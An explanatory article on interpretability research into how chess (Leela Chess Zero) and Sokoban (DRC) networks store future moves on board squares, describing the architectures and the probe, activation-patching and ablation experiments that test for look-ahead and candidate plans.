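# Plans and future moves stored on board squares in chess, Sokoban and gridworld networks

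## The networks, the games and the methods used to read them

Some neural networks that play board games or steer a figure through a grid store information about moves they have yet to make. Much of this information is in the activations for the square it concerns. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. If a chess network's best line will bring a rook to h4, for example, researchers would look for information about that move in the activations for h4.

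This layout bears on whether, and where, an observer can find the other moves a network considered when it picked one, which is hard to determine for most networks. The output alone is not enough. A chess network that gives 60% to one move and 25% to another may have traced both several moves deep, or it may have traced neither and based both numbers on rules of thumb, such as the usual value of a capture. A candidate is any move, line or route that the network could choose, whether or not it does. Most candidates are never played out on the board, so an observer has to look inside the network to find them.

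Two networks supply most of the evidence: the policy network of a chess engine, and a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Leela without its search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine of the same kind as DeepMind's AlphaZero. In ordinary play it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and spends more visits on moves that look promising. The search counts its visits to each move, so those counts show which candidate moves the full engine considered.

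*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass. The version studied, T82, has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It has one vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each word or piece of a word, and each layer updates all 64. The original network also takes in a history of earlier positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a copy that needs only the current position, so that they could alter a board without making up the earlier positions. The copy plays as well as the original.

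T82 learned from games that an earlier Leela had played with tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the training target for each position as the share of search visits each move received. The network therefore had to approximate, in one pass, the result of a search through many continuations. This gives some reason to suspect look-ahead inside the network, though a large enough set of pattern-matching rules might approximate the same target.

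On its own, the network plays far better than most amateurs by either of two sets of ratings. The 2024 paper gives a rating above 2600 on the chess server Lichess, but its appendix attributes that figure to a bot running a slightly smaller Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues put T82 on Lichess, where it reached 2099 in blitz, 2237 in rapid and 2306 in bullet, the fastest of the three. They had it pick its first five moves partly at random for variety, which may have lowered its ratings.

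The papers on Leela count a move as one action by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. A line is a sequence of moves by both players, and the principal variation is the best line. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The landing square, where the piece ends up, is g6 for the first two moves of this line and h4 for the third. (The papers call it the "target square", a phrase that means something else in Sokoban.)

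### Sokoban and the DRC

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If it steps into a square that holds a box, the box slides one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Researchers use the game to study planning because a push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable many steps before the problem becomes apparent.

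Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes and four targets. They used model-free reinforcement learning, so the network had no explicit model of the game and no hand-written search procedure. It learned only from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, minus 1 for pushing one off, and minus 0.01 for every step.

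The architecture is called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory consists of channels, which are grids of numbers with the same shape as the board. Each layer has 32 channels for its output and another 32 for an internal store called the cell state, so it holds 64 numbers for each square.

The name DRC(3,3) stands for three layers run three times per step. One pass through all the layers is a tick. With *s* for the whole memory, *i* for the encoded picture of the board and *f* for the work of one tick, a single step of the game computes

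*s*ₜ = *f*( *f*( *f*( *s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ ), *i*ₜ ), *i*ₜ ).

The weights inside *f* are the same at every tick. The network performs nine layers of computation before each action, and its memory after the last tick carries over to the next step. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. A ResNet, a standard feed-forward image network, solved 96% with about 25 times as many parameters.

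In the result that drew most attention, Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the ticks went on as usual. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler fully connected LSTM showed no such gain. Later papers call these idle steps "thinking steps".

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels that clearly show the value of extra thinking time. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. Their DRC solved none of 200 such levels (25 designs, rotated and mirrored) when it had to act at once, but solved the vast majority when it had enough thinking steps first.

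A DRC trained at FAR.AI, a research organisation, also walks in circles, often near the start of a level. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of these cycles disappeared when they gave the network as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken, just before it would have begun.

Something in the network's memory evidently improves over successive ticks, but behaviour cannot show what it is. Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, such as good use of extra time, and left the inner workings open. The network might hold one route and lengthen it, or hold several and discard the bad ones.

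The studies of network internals used two separately trained DRC(3,3) networks, which are easy to confuse. Bush and colleagues' network plays on 8-by-8 boards and receives each square as a symbolic code for wall, floor, box and so on. FAR.AI's network, which Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, has 1.29 million parameters and receives 10-by-10 colour images with one pixel per square. The outer ring of each image is always wall, so the playable area is also 8 by 8. The two networks do not share weights, so there is no reason to expect a channel in one to match the channel with the same number in the other.

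### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Each of Bush and colleagues' probes takes the 32 cell-state numbers that one layer holds at a square and scores five answers: the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. The score for answer *k* is a weighted sum, *l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of 32 numbers and *w*ₖ is the list of weights for that answer. With 32 weights for each of the five answers, a probe has only 160 parameters. To get the correct answers for training, the researchers let the agent play on and recorded what it did.

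A probe that scores well shows that the network contains the information, provided that the probe did not compute the answer itself. To control for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board and counted only the improvement over those probes as evidence that the network contained the information.

A probe can show that a network holds information without showing that the network uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) argue that to show use, one has to edit the activations so that the probe's reading changes, then check whether the behaviour changes to match. Their probe for the agent's future path scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in only 7% of cases. For the paths of boxes, the figures were 86 and 49%. A weak effect can also result from how the test is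 set up. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the same network and again got a lower score for agent movement. They traced this to timing, because that information affects the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their test had mixed the two situations.

Probes are also an unreliable way to find candidate routes, because their training labels come from what the agent went on to do. If a probe shows a route that the agent later drops, the route may be a candidate or a probe error. If it shows nothing, the network could still represent an unplayed route in a form that the probe never learned to detect.

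Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. In the puzzle with the rook mate on h4, Jenner and colleagues first run Leela on the real position, then on a "corrupted" copy with a small change on h6, chosen so that the knight move no longer works. In a third run, they use the real position again but overwrite the vector of a single square, say h4, at one layer with its value from the corrupted run, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the h4 vector at that layer contained something that the output depended on.

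The papers measure how far an intervention lowers a move's probability by the reduction in its log odds. A move with probability *p* has log odds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), using natural logarithms. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 gave an average reduction of 1.88. For a move that starts at 50%, this reduction takes the log odds from 0 to −1.88 and the odds from 1 to e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, so the probability falls to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same reduction takes a 90% move only to about 58%. A given reduction always divides the odds by the same factor (about 6.6 in this case), so puzzles where the network starts out confident can be compared with puzzles where it does not.

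Patching detects only what differs between the two positions, so the choice of corruption determines what the test can find. Patching one square at a time can also miss an effect that is spread over many squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that probes find information about the opponent's replies in Leela where patching gives no conclusive sign of it. A fall in the odds of the best move shows only that the patched square matters to that move. To learn about a rival move, the experimenter has to measure its odds as well.

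Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper to FAR.AI's DRC, after sorting its channels into 59 that appeared to hold future paths and 37 that did not. At each step, they wiped what a group of channels had stored earlier and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Wiping the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. To compare groups of equal size, they also wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

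This kind of ablation shows that the network depends on the stored contents, but not what those contents are. A cruder version that feeds the network zeros can mislead, because if such zeros never occurred in training, the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Letting the channels refill from the current board was a way to reduce that risk.

### What "several candidates" could mean

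Saying that a network considers several options can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A network may hold plans one after another. On one Sokoban level, FAR.AI's box probe at first shows the fourth box going down and right, and later shows a different route, which the agent then takes. The network had two plans for that box during the episode, but perhaps never both at once. Taufeeque and colleagues interpreted the episode this way in 2024 and reported no evidence of simultaneous plans.

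A network may also hold plans for different pieces at the same time. A Sokoban level with four boxes needs four routes, and Bush and colleagues saw their agent extend several of them during the same ticks. These routes are all parts of one solution, so counting each as a candidate would wrongly give four alternatives.

In Sokoban, rival plans for one piece are two routes for the same box that are active at the same tick, though the agent can use only one. In chess, they are two lines that begin with different first moves and are present at the same layer. Cruz looked for such lines in 609 puzzles, choosing positions where Leela splits its probability about evenly between two first moves. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all mechanism in the DRC, in which the stronger of two conflicting path segments suppresses the weaker. This requires both segments to be active at least briefly.

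A plan may stay readable in a network's activations even after the network rejects it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output favours another. In these puzzles, probes can still read later moves of the winning line from the activations.

Holding rival plans at the same time is neither required for search nor proof of it, though it comes closest to what most people mean by weighing options. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A program can do that with one plan in memory at a time, by trying a route, recording how it turns out and moving on to the next. A network can also hold two routes at once until the stronger signal suppresses the weaker, without estimating where either one leads. Jenner and colleagues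 did not test whether Leela compares lines of play. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan in the DRC, found none, and concluded, with what they called low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense.

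## How network design ties activations to board squares

Leela and the DRC both keep a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every board square from the input to the last layer, which narrows the search for where a plan is stored. Training determines what each vector represents, so the claim that the h4 vector contains information about a rook move to h4 combines a fact about the architecture with an inference about what the network learned.

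### One vector per square in Leela

Leela receives a position as 12 grids of ones and zeros, one for each type of piece on each side. Each square therefore has 12 numbers, at most one of which is a 1, plus a few numbers for castling rights and similar information that are the same for every square. The network appends a positional code of 64 ones and zeros, which marks the squares that some type of piece could reach from that square in one move. On an empty board, the code for a1 has 23 ones (14 along the rank and file, 7 on the diagonal and 2 a knight's move away), and the code for d4 has 35. No two squares have the same code. A single linear map then turns each square's list of numbers into a vector of 768 numbers.

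Each of the 15 layers updates these vectors in two stages. First, the attention stage computes a weight for every pair of squares and adds to each vector a weighted mix of information from the others. Then an MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each vector separately, and the layer adds the result to that vector. These additions are called residual connections. Because the layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, the h4 vector after layer 10 still contains the input's description of h4 as one component. The normalisation after each addition rescales each vector but doesn't move information between squares.

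The policy head then scores the moves. It has two MLPs, which share their first layer and process each final vector separately. One produces a vector *s* that describes the square as a source, and the other a vector *t* that describes it as a landing square, both with 768 numbers. The score for moving a piece from square *a* to square *b* is their dot product:

score(*a*, *b*) = *s*(*a*) · *t*(*b*).

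If the 64 source vectors are the rows of a matrix *S* and the 64 landing vectors the rows of a matrix *T*, one multiplication gives all the scores:

*S* *T*ᵀ, of size (64 × 768) × (768 × 64) = 64 × 64.

The head removes illegal moves from this table of 4,096 entries and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Pawn promotions need some extra machinery.

In the puzzle that ends with a rook mate, the rook goes from d4 to h4. If that move were available now, the head would score it as *s*(d4) · *t*(h4), without using the final vectors of the other 62 squares. The architecture would therefore require anything the network had worked out about the move to be in the d4 and h4 vectors by the last layer. But the rook move comes third, and the head scores only moves that a player could make now. The network could keep information about the rook move anywhere, as long as the result reached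 the squares of the first move by the last layer.

Leela's policy head led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares of those moves. One reason to expect this is that the layers already have to gather information about possible moves on the squares involved, and the same weights could be used for moves further ahead. A second reason is parameter efficiency. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a newer design for chess networks that also has one vector per square and a policy head of the same form. They argue that this layout needs fewer parameters because each vector can specialise in its own square instead of representing the entire board. Both reasons make the guess plausible, but only experiments on the trained network can confirm it.

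### A board-shaped memory in the DRC

The DRC keeps the shape of the board because its layers are convolutional. Guez and colleagues' original network receives an 80-by-80-pixel picture in which each square of the level takes up 8 by 8 pixels. The first two layers shrink the picture by factors of 4 and 2, to a 10-by-10 grid with one cell per square. Bush and colleagues' network takes symbolic input, so no shrinking is needed.

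From there on, each recurrent layer uses kernels of 3 by 3 cells. To compute new values at a cell, a kernel takes a weighted sum over that cell and its eight neighbours:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *φ*( Σ *W*(*dx*, *dy*) *h*(*x* + *dx*, *y* + *dy*) + … ), where *dx* and *dy* each take the values −1, 0 and 1.

Here *h*(*x*, *y*) is the list of 32 numbers at a cell, *W*(*dx*, *dy*) is a 32-by-32 table of weights for each of the nine offsets, and *φ* is a function that squashes the result into a fixed range. The dots stand for similar sums over the encoded board and the output of the layer below, plus a constant. The weights do not depend on *x* or *y*, so the same kernel runs at every cell. Zeros replace the missing neighbours at the edge of the board, so an 8-by-8 grid stays 8-by-8.

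The results of these sums control the memory. Each number in the cell state changes according to

*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *j*,

where *f* sets how much of the old value stays and *i* × *j* is the new material. This update works on each number separately, so what a cell stored earlier stays in that cell unless a later convolution carries a copy elsewhere.

Information therefore moves at most one square per recurrent layer by this route, including diagonally. A signal needs seven layers to cross an 8-by-8 board from corner to corner, which fits within the DRC(3,3)'s nine layers per step. Leela's older networks were also convolutional and had the same limit. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a report from the volunteer project that develops Leela, notes that information about a piece on h8 must be passed along at least seven times to reach a1, and calls this the design's main drawback.

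In FAR.AI's DRC, the encoder and the first kernel together already cover a patch of 9 by 9 squares. Plans still grow more slowly than the kernels allow. On a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plan activations reach 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps, or 36 layers.

The DRC's short-range kernels favour storing route information near the route. Suppose the network has marked that a box will move right from a square. To extend the route, it must mark the next square, which a 3-by-3 kernel can do in one layer only if the first mark is nearby. Bush and colleagues similarly argue that facts about single squares are natural units for a plan, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours.

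Shared kernels also limit where the information can go. They can shift it by a fixed distance or collect it at a landmark such as the agent, but they cannot send each square's information to its own arbitrary location, because they treat all cells alike except at the edges. (For the same reason, Guez and colleagues added a channel with ones along the border so that the network could detect the edge.) Many channels in FAR.AI's network have a fixed shift of a square or two relative to the level, so Taufeeque and colleagues estimated an offset for each of the 96 output channels and corrected for it before reading them. Without this correction, the information would appear to be about the wrong squares.

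Leela has no comparable restriction in its middle layers. Attention can move information from any square to any other, and the positional code makes every square distinguishable, so a trained network could in principle rearrange the squares' information after the first layer and restore it before the last. The DRC's output head, unlike Leela's, does not tie activations to squares. It flattens the whole grid into one list and feeds it to an MLP with 256 units, using different weights for every cell (10 × 10 × 32 × 256 = 819,200 weights in FAR.AI's network). The output is a direction for the agent rather than a pair of squares, so the head does not require the network to store a box's route on the squares the box crosses.

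### Addresses and contents

If information about future moves does stay on the squares involved, each candidate has an address and a content. The address is a square, or in chess a source and a landing square, and an observer can read it off from the position of a vector in the network without decoding a single activation. The content is what will happen there. In Sokoban it is the direction in which a box or the agent will leave the square; in chess it is the role the square plays in the move, and which piece is involved. Two routes that cross different squares leave marks in different cells. To check for the second route, an observer can look at the squares that only that route crosses. (Rival moves that share a square are harder to separate.)

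Sharing weights across squares also makes the content easier to decode. Since the DRC's kernels are the same everywhere, a channel that marks a push to the right at one cell should mark it at the others too, so a probe trained on some squares should work on all of them. Leela's policy head decodes squares in this way, applying the same two MLPs to all 64 vectors.

The savings are easy to calculate for an 8-by-8 Sokoban board with 32 numbers per cell and five possible answers (four directions and "never"). Leaving out constant terms, the sizes of four possible linear probes are:

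| What the probe reads | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, same weights everywhere | 32 × 5 | 160 |
| A cell and its eight neighbours, same weights everywhere | 9 × 32 × 5 | 1,440 |
| One cell, separate weights for each square | 64 × 32 × 5 | 10,240 |
| The whole grid, to answer for all 64 squares | (8 × 8 × 32) × (64 × 5) | 655,360 |

The smallest probe has 1/4,096 as many weights as the largest. Letting each answer depend only on its own cell reduces the number by a factor of 64, and using the same weights at every cell reduces it by another factor of 64. Bush and colleagues trained the two smallest kinds, which they considered unlikely to overfit. The smallest, with 160 weights, did almost as well as the one that also reads neighbouring cells, which is evidence that their network stores information about a square at the matching cell.

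A small probe is less able to compute the answer itself, and it learns from more examples. Every board supplies 64 labelled squares for the same 160 weights, so a push to the left in one corner helps the probe recognise a push to the left in another. The largest probe has to learn each square separately, including squares where the agent hardly ever pushes a box. A shared probe that learned "left" from pushes the agent made can also be applied to a square on an unplayed route, where the agent made none. Its reading there is not proof of a candidate route, but the largest probe would have had few examples to learn from at such a square.

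### Networks without addresses

Many networks for the same games don't tie activations to particular squares. Guez and colleagues also trained a version of their Sokoban agent with ordinary LSTMs in place of the convolutional ones. In this version, a fully connected layer first reduces the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200, none of which corresponds to a particular square. With the same amount of training, this agent solved 74% of test levels, while the DRC(3,3) solved 99%. The gap suggests that a board-shaped memory is useful for Sokoban, but it doesn't show what the DRC stores in that memory.

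Chess networks vary in the same way. Monroe and colleagues note that Allie, a network that predicts human moves, takes the moves played so far as input, so it has a vector for each past move and none for a square such as h4. In Maia-2, another predictor of human play, each vector corresponds to a convolutional channel that spans the whole board. Both networks might represent future moves, but a vector's position would not indicate which squares those moves involve.

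Language models differ most from networks with a vector for each board square. A chess network has a vector for h4 from the start, whether or not a rook ever lands there. A language model also has one vector per position, but its positions are places in a text, and a word it has not yet written has no position. If it prepares a word in advance, it has to store the information at a position in the earlier text.

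*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it was already preparing for the word "rabbit" at the break between the two lines, according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. If it was also preparing for a rival such as "habit" at that point, the two words would share one vector, so location could not distinguish them.

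An observer then has to separate candidates by their content alone. The study used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the original network's MLPs. It has a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Two candidate words would appear as two separate features at the same position. Each word needs its own feature, which a researcher has to find and label. In Sokoban, by contrast, five patterns are enough for all 320 combinations of a square and an answer.

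Researchers can still experiment on candidates that aren't tied to a location, such as the rhymes a language model might use. *What's the Plan?*, a 2026 study of several language models, found that simpler methods are enough to change which rhyme a model produces. It used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. However, a researcher must pick a rhyme before steering towards it, whereas in a chess network they can scan all 64 squares without deciding in advance which candidate to look for.

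### Shortcuts across the whole board

Leela and the DRC both contain components that spread information over the entire board, so a square's vector can also hold information about other squares. The most unusual of these components in Leela is smolgen, which adjusts the attention between every pair of squares based on the whole position. The developers reasoned that distant squares should influence each other less in a closed position, where pawns block the lines, than in an open one.

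Lc0 gives the steps, with sizes that vary between networks. Smolgen first reduces each square's vector to 32 numbers and joins the results into one list of 2,048. It compresses that list to 256 numbers, derives from them another 256 for each attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer), and expands these to 4,096, one for each ordered pair of squares. The attention score between squares *a* and *b* then becomes, apart from a scaling constant,

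*q*(*a*) · *k*(*b*) + *B*(*a*, *b*),

where *q*(*a*) and *k*(*b*) come from the vectors of the two squares, as in any transformer, and *B*(*a*, *b*) is smolgen's contribution. Lc0 estimates that smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50% larger, for a 10% loss of speed.

The term *B* changes how much one square's vector takes from another's, but it adds nothing to the vectors directly. The compression to 256 numbers also leaves little room for the details of a sequence of moves. Monroe and colleagues used a component built almost the same way as smolgen and found that it responds mainly to general features, such as the stage of the game, rather than to the positions of individual pieces. If that also holds for the Leela network T82, smolgen is unlikely to store plans.

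Smolgen complicates activation patching. Overwriting the h4 vector also changes the input to smolgen, which can change the attention between any two squares in later layers. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from changed attention elsewhere on the board instead of from lost information about h4. Jenner and colleagues expect smolgen to make it much harder to explain how attention patterns arise, and they worked with the combined attention scores without separating the two terms.

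There is a more direct reason for caution with later Leela networks, because a square's vector can hold information about the whole board. In BT3 and BT4, every square's vector includes a summary of all the pieces before the first layer runs. In layer 12 of BT4, about half of the attention heads draw heavily on b2, b4 and a3, whichever square is receiving the information. Lc0 suggests that these three squares may store facts about the whole board. If so, patching b2 could change the probability of a move unrelated to b2. Monroe and colleagues describe activations in their design as directly attributable to squares. Each vector does belong to one square, but some vectors in BT4 may hold information about something else.

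The DRC's shortcut is a pooling step. After each tick, the network takes each channel's maximum and mean over the whole board, giving 64 numbers per layer. A linear map turns these into 32 numbers, which the network copies to every cell as an extra input for the next tick. The maximum can show that a channel is strongly active somewhere, but not where. Guez and colleagues added pooling so that information could travel faster than the kernels allow. Without it, their agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed equally well.

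In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels, one per direction, that mark the agent's next action on the square where it stands. Four more channels pool the values of these, and the one for the coming move activates on every square of the board. Editing this second group changed the agent's action as intended in 99.7% of cases. The network therefore acts on this part of its plan, but just before the action, the clearest record of the move isn't tied to a particular square.

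## Future moves stored on landing squares in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores information about later moves on the landing squares of those moves. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, so they tested this guess on positions where it probably has to. A strong player can often find a good move by general principles, and a network that did the same would not need to represent a rook move two turns away.

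### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with about 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, which contains at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. Early experiments on tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. In an online summary of the work, Jenner attributes this to puzzles that were easy to solve by pattern matching.

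The researchers therefore used a much weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded every puzzle in which Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line, because simple rules might be enough to find such a move. They also required Leela to give at least 50% to each of the player's moves. They kept only puzzles that Leela solves because, according to the published version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues, their methods check for one specific line inside the network. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and nobody knows which one to look for.

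The last filter kept only puzzles where Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%. If the opponent has two good replies, the player's follow-up may depend on which one is played, so there is no single third move to find. The researchers set their thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not check how the choice affected their later results. Cruz, who reused the dataset, gives slightly stricter thresholds for Little Demon 2, under 5% for the first move and over 70% for the reply.

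The filters left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. The findings apply to this small and unusual group, and Jenner notes that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The filters also favour sacrifices, in which the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and most of the effects are stronger in those puzzles. Because each puzzle has one clearly best line, the dataset can't show whether Leela represents rival lines. Cruz's experiment with two competing first moves and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examine that question.

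### Choosing the altered positions

Activation patching needs a second position for each puzzle, and choosing that position carelessly makes the test useless. If the two positions differ greatly, almost every activation differs too, and overwriting almost any of them disrupts the network's output. Patching from a random other puzzle made many parts of the network seem important. Small handmade changes to the original position worked far better, provided that they spoiled the best move for a reason that was hard to see.

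Little Demon 2 allowed them to automate this choice. For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It throws out illegal positions and then applies three tests:

- Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%.
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move must fall by no more than 0.2. A move at 5%, for instance, may drop to about 4.1% but no lower.
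- The position must not become much better for the player, since the old best move might then lose probability only because a spectacular new one had appeared.

From the boards that pass, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities least overall. The change to the board then strongly affects Leela but hardly affects Little Demon 2, which relies on simpler rules. Patching identifies the parts of Leela that respond to the change, which are most likely to explain why Leela solves the puzzle and the weaker network does not.

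### From h6 to h4 to g6

In the puzzle with the knight move to g6 and the rook mate on h4, the altered board differs from the real one only on h6, so before the first layer the two runs have identical vectors on every other square. Overwriting the h6 vector at that point would turn the real run into the altered one, and overwriting any other square's vector would change nothing. The difference spreads as the layers mix information between squares, and patching shows where it affects the network's output.

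At an early layer, h6 still has the strongest effect on the probability of the knight move. In the middle layers, the strongest effect comes from h4, where the rook would give mate two moves later. In the late layers, it comes from g6, where the knight lands. h6 has to matter at the start because it is the only square that differs, and g6 has to matter at the end because the policy head uses its vector to score the knight move. The network's design does not require h4 to matter in between.

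The averages over all 22,500 puzzles show the same pattern. At layer 10, the average reduction for the landing square of the third move is 1.88. To see whether other squares matter as much, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, and averaged these maxima. The result was 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%. The landing square of the third move has more than three times this effect, even though the comparison favours the other squares by using the most influential one in each puzzle.

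Because of the filters, replacing the whole board with the altered one lowers the best move's probability from at least 50% to under 10%, a fall of at least 2.2 in log odds and often much more. By comparison, overwriting one of the 64 vectors two thirds of the way through the network lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average.

The average effect hides a lot of variation between puzzles. In *38.3* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect even after all the filtering. He and his colleagues looked at several of these by hand and could usually explain the absence, but he conceded that this might not convince readers. When there is an effect, it tends to be large, with a move's probability often falling from 50 or 60% to around 10%.

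The published paper reports that the results also hold for Leela's value network, which estimates who will win. This is probably because the value and policy networks share all 15 layers and differ only in their output heads.

### One attention entry that links two moves

The h4 vector can affect the choice of the knight move only if attention carries its information to g6 or the knight's source square. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, and each head has an attention weight, or entry, for every ordered pair of squares.

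Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In this head, the landing square of the first move often attended strongly to the landing square of the third (in the example, g6 attends to h4). The entry for these two landing squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries in 29.8% of puzzles.

They then set only this entry to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries for each position (15 × 24 × 4,096). In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, however, zeroing those other entries had the larger effect.

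The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning time in the game. Within a single forward pass, the head copies information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The timing of this copying agrees with the patching results, where the landing square of the third move matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the landing square of the first move matters most after layer 12.

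Measurements of playing strength by layer also fit this timing. Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the vectors after each layer to find out how well Leela would play if the later layers added nothing. In a tournament between these cut-down versions, the rating rose only from 993 after layer 5 to 1117 after layer 11. Layer 12 added 239 points, and the layers after it added another 912. If the network works out future moves on their own squares, its play should stay weak until late layers bring the results to the squares of the first move. But layer 12 has 23 other heads, and the largest gains come after it, so L12H12 can't account for the whole rise.

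It can't be the only link between the moves of a line either. In most puzzles, removing the entry lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, and the researchers expect other heads to do similar work.

### Heads that follow a piece's moves

The rook matters on h4 because it gives mate there. To use this, a network would have to work out the effects of a piece on a square it has not yet reached. Many of Leela's heads have attention patterns that would suit this task. In a "knight head", each square mainly reads from squares a knight's move away, and bishop and rook heads follow the lines along which those pieces move. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads, out of the network's 360, are spread fairly evenly through the layers.

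The researchers proposed that these heads help to analyse the consequences of future moves. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could carry that information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. To test this, they blocked information leaving the landing square of the third move, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they would set to zero every entry in the 29 rook heads that carries information from h4 to another square, except the entry that carries it to d4. They kept that entry so that the network could still represent the move itself and would lose only its consequences.

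They ran this experiment on puzzles whose lines continue past the third move, so that there were consequences left to work out. The knight-to-g6 puzzle illustrates the method but was not measured, because it ends in mate on the third move. In 60% of the measured puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types or the outflow from a random square had little effect.

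The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12 because this ablation removes well over a thousand entries instead of one. The two controls are more informative because they show that the damage depends on both the square and the type of piece, which would be hard to explain by general disruption of the network. The experiment does not show what information the heads carry. A rook head could take information from h4 for simpler reasons than tracing a future rook's attack, and the researchers say these heads probably have many uses unrelated to look-ahead.

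### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching h4 shows that the first move depends on something in that square's vector, but doesn't show what. Jenner and colleagues used a probe to test whether they could read the third move itself from Leela's activations. They modelled the probe on the head L12H12. If L12H12 can find the third move's landing square by comparing other squares' vectors with the one on the first move's landing square, a probe that makes the same kind of comparison should find it too.

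Let *t*₁ and *t*₃ be the landing squares of the first and third moves, and *h*(*y*) the vector of 768 numbers on square *y* after some layer. The probability that the third move lands on *y* is

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmaxᵧ( *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c* ).

The matrices *U* and *V* each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32, and the score is the dot product of the two shortened vectors plus a learned constant *c*. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Such a probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each vector separately. In the example, the probe receives g6 as *t*₁, which is visible in Leela's output, and compares the g6 vector with every other vector on the board. It should give h4 the highest score.

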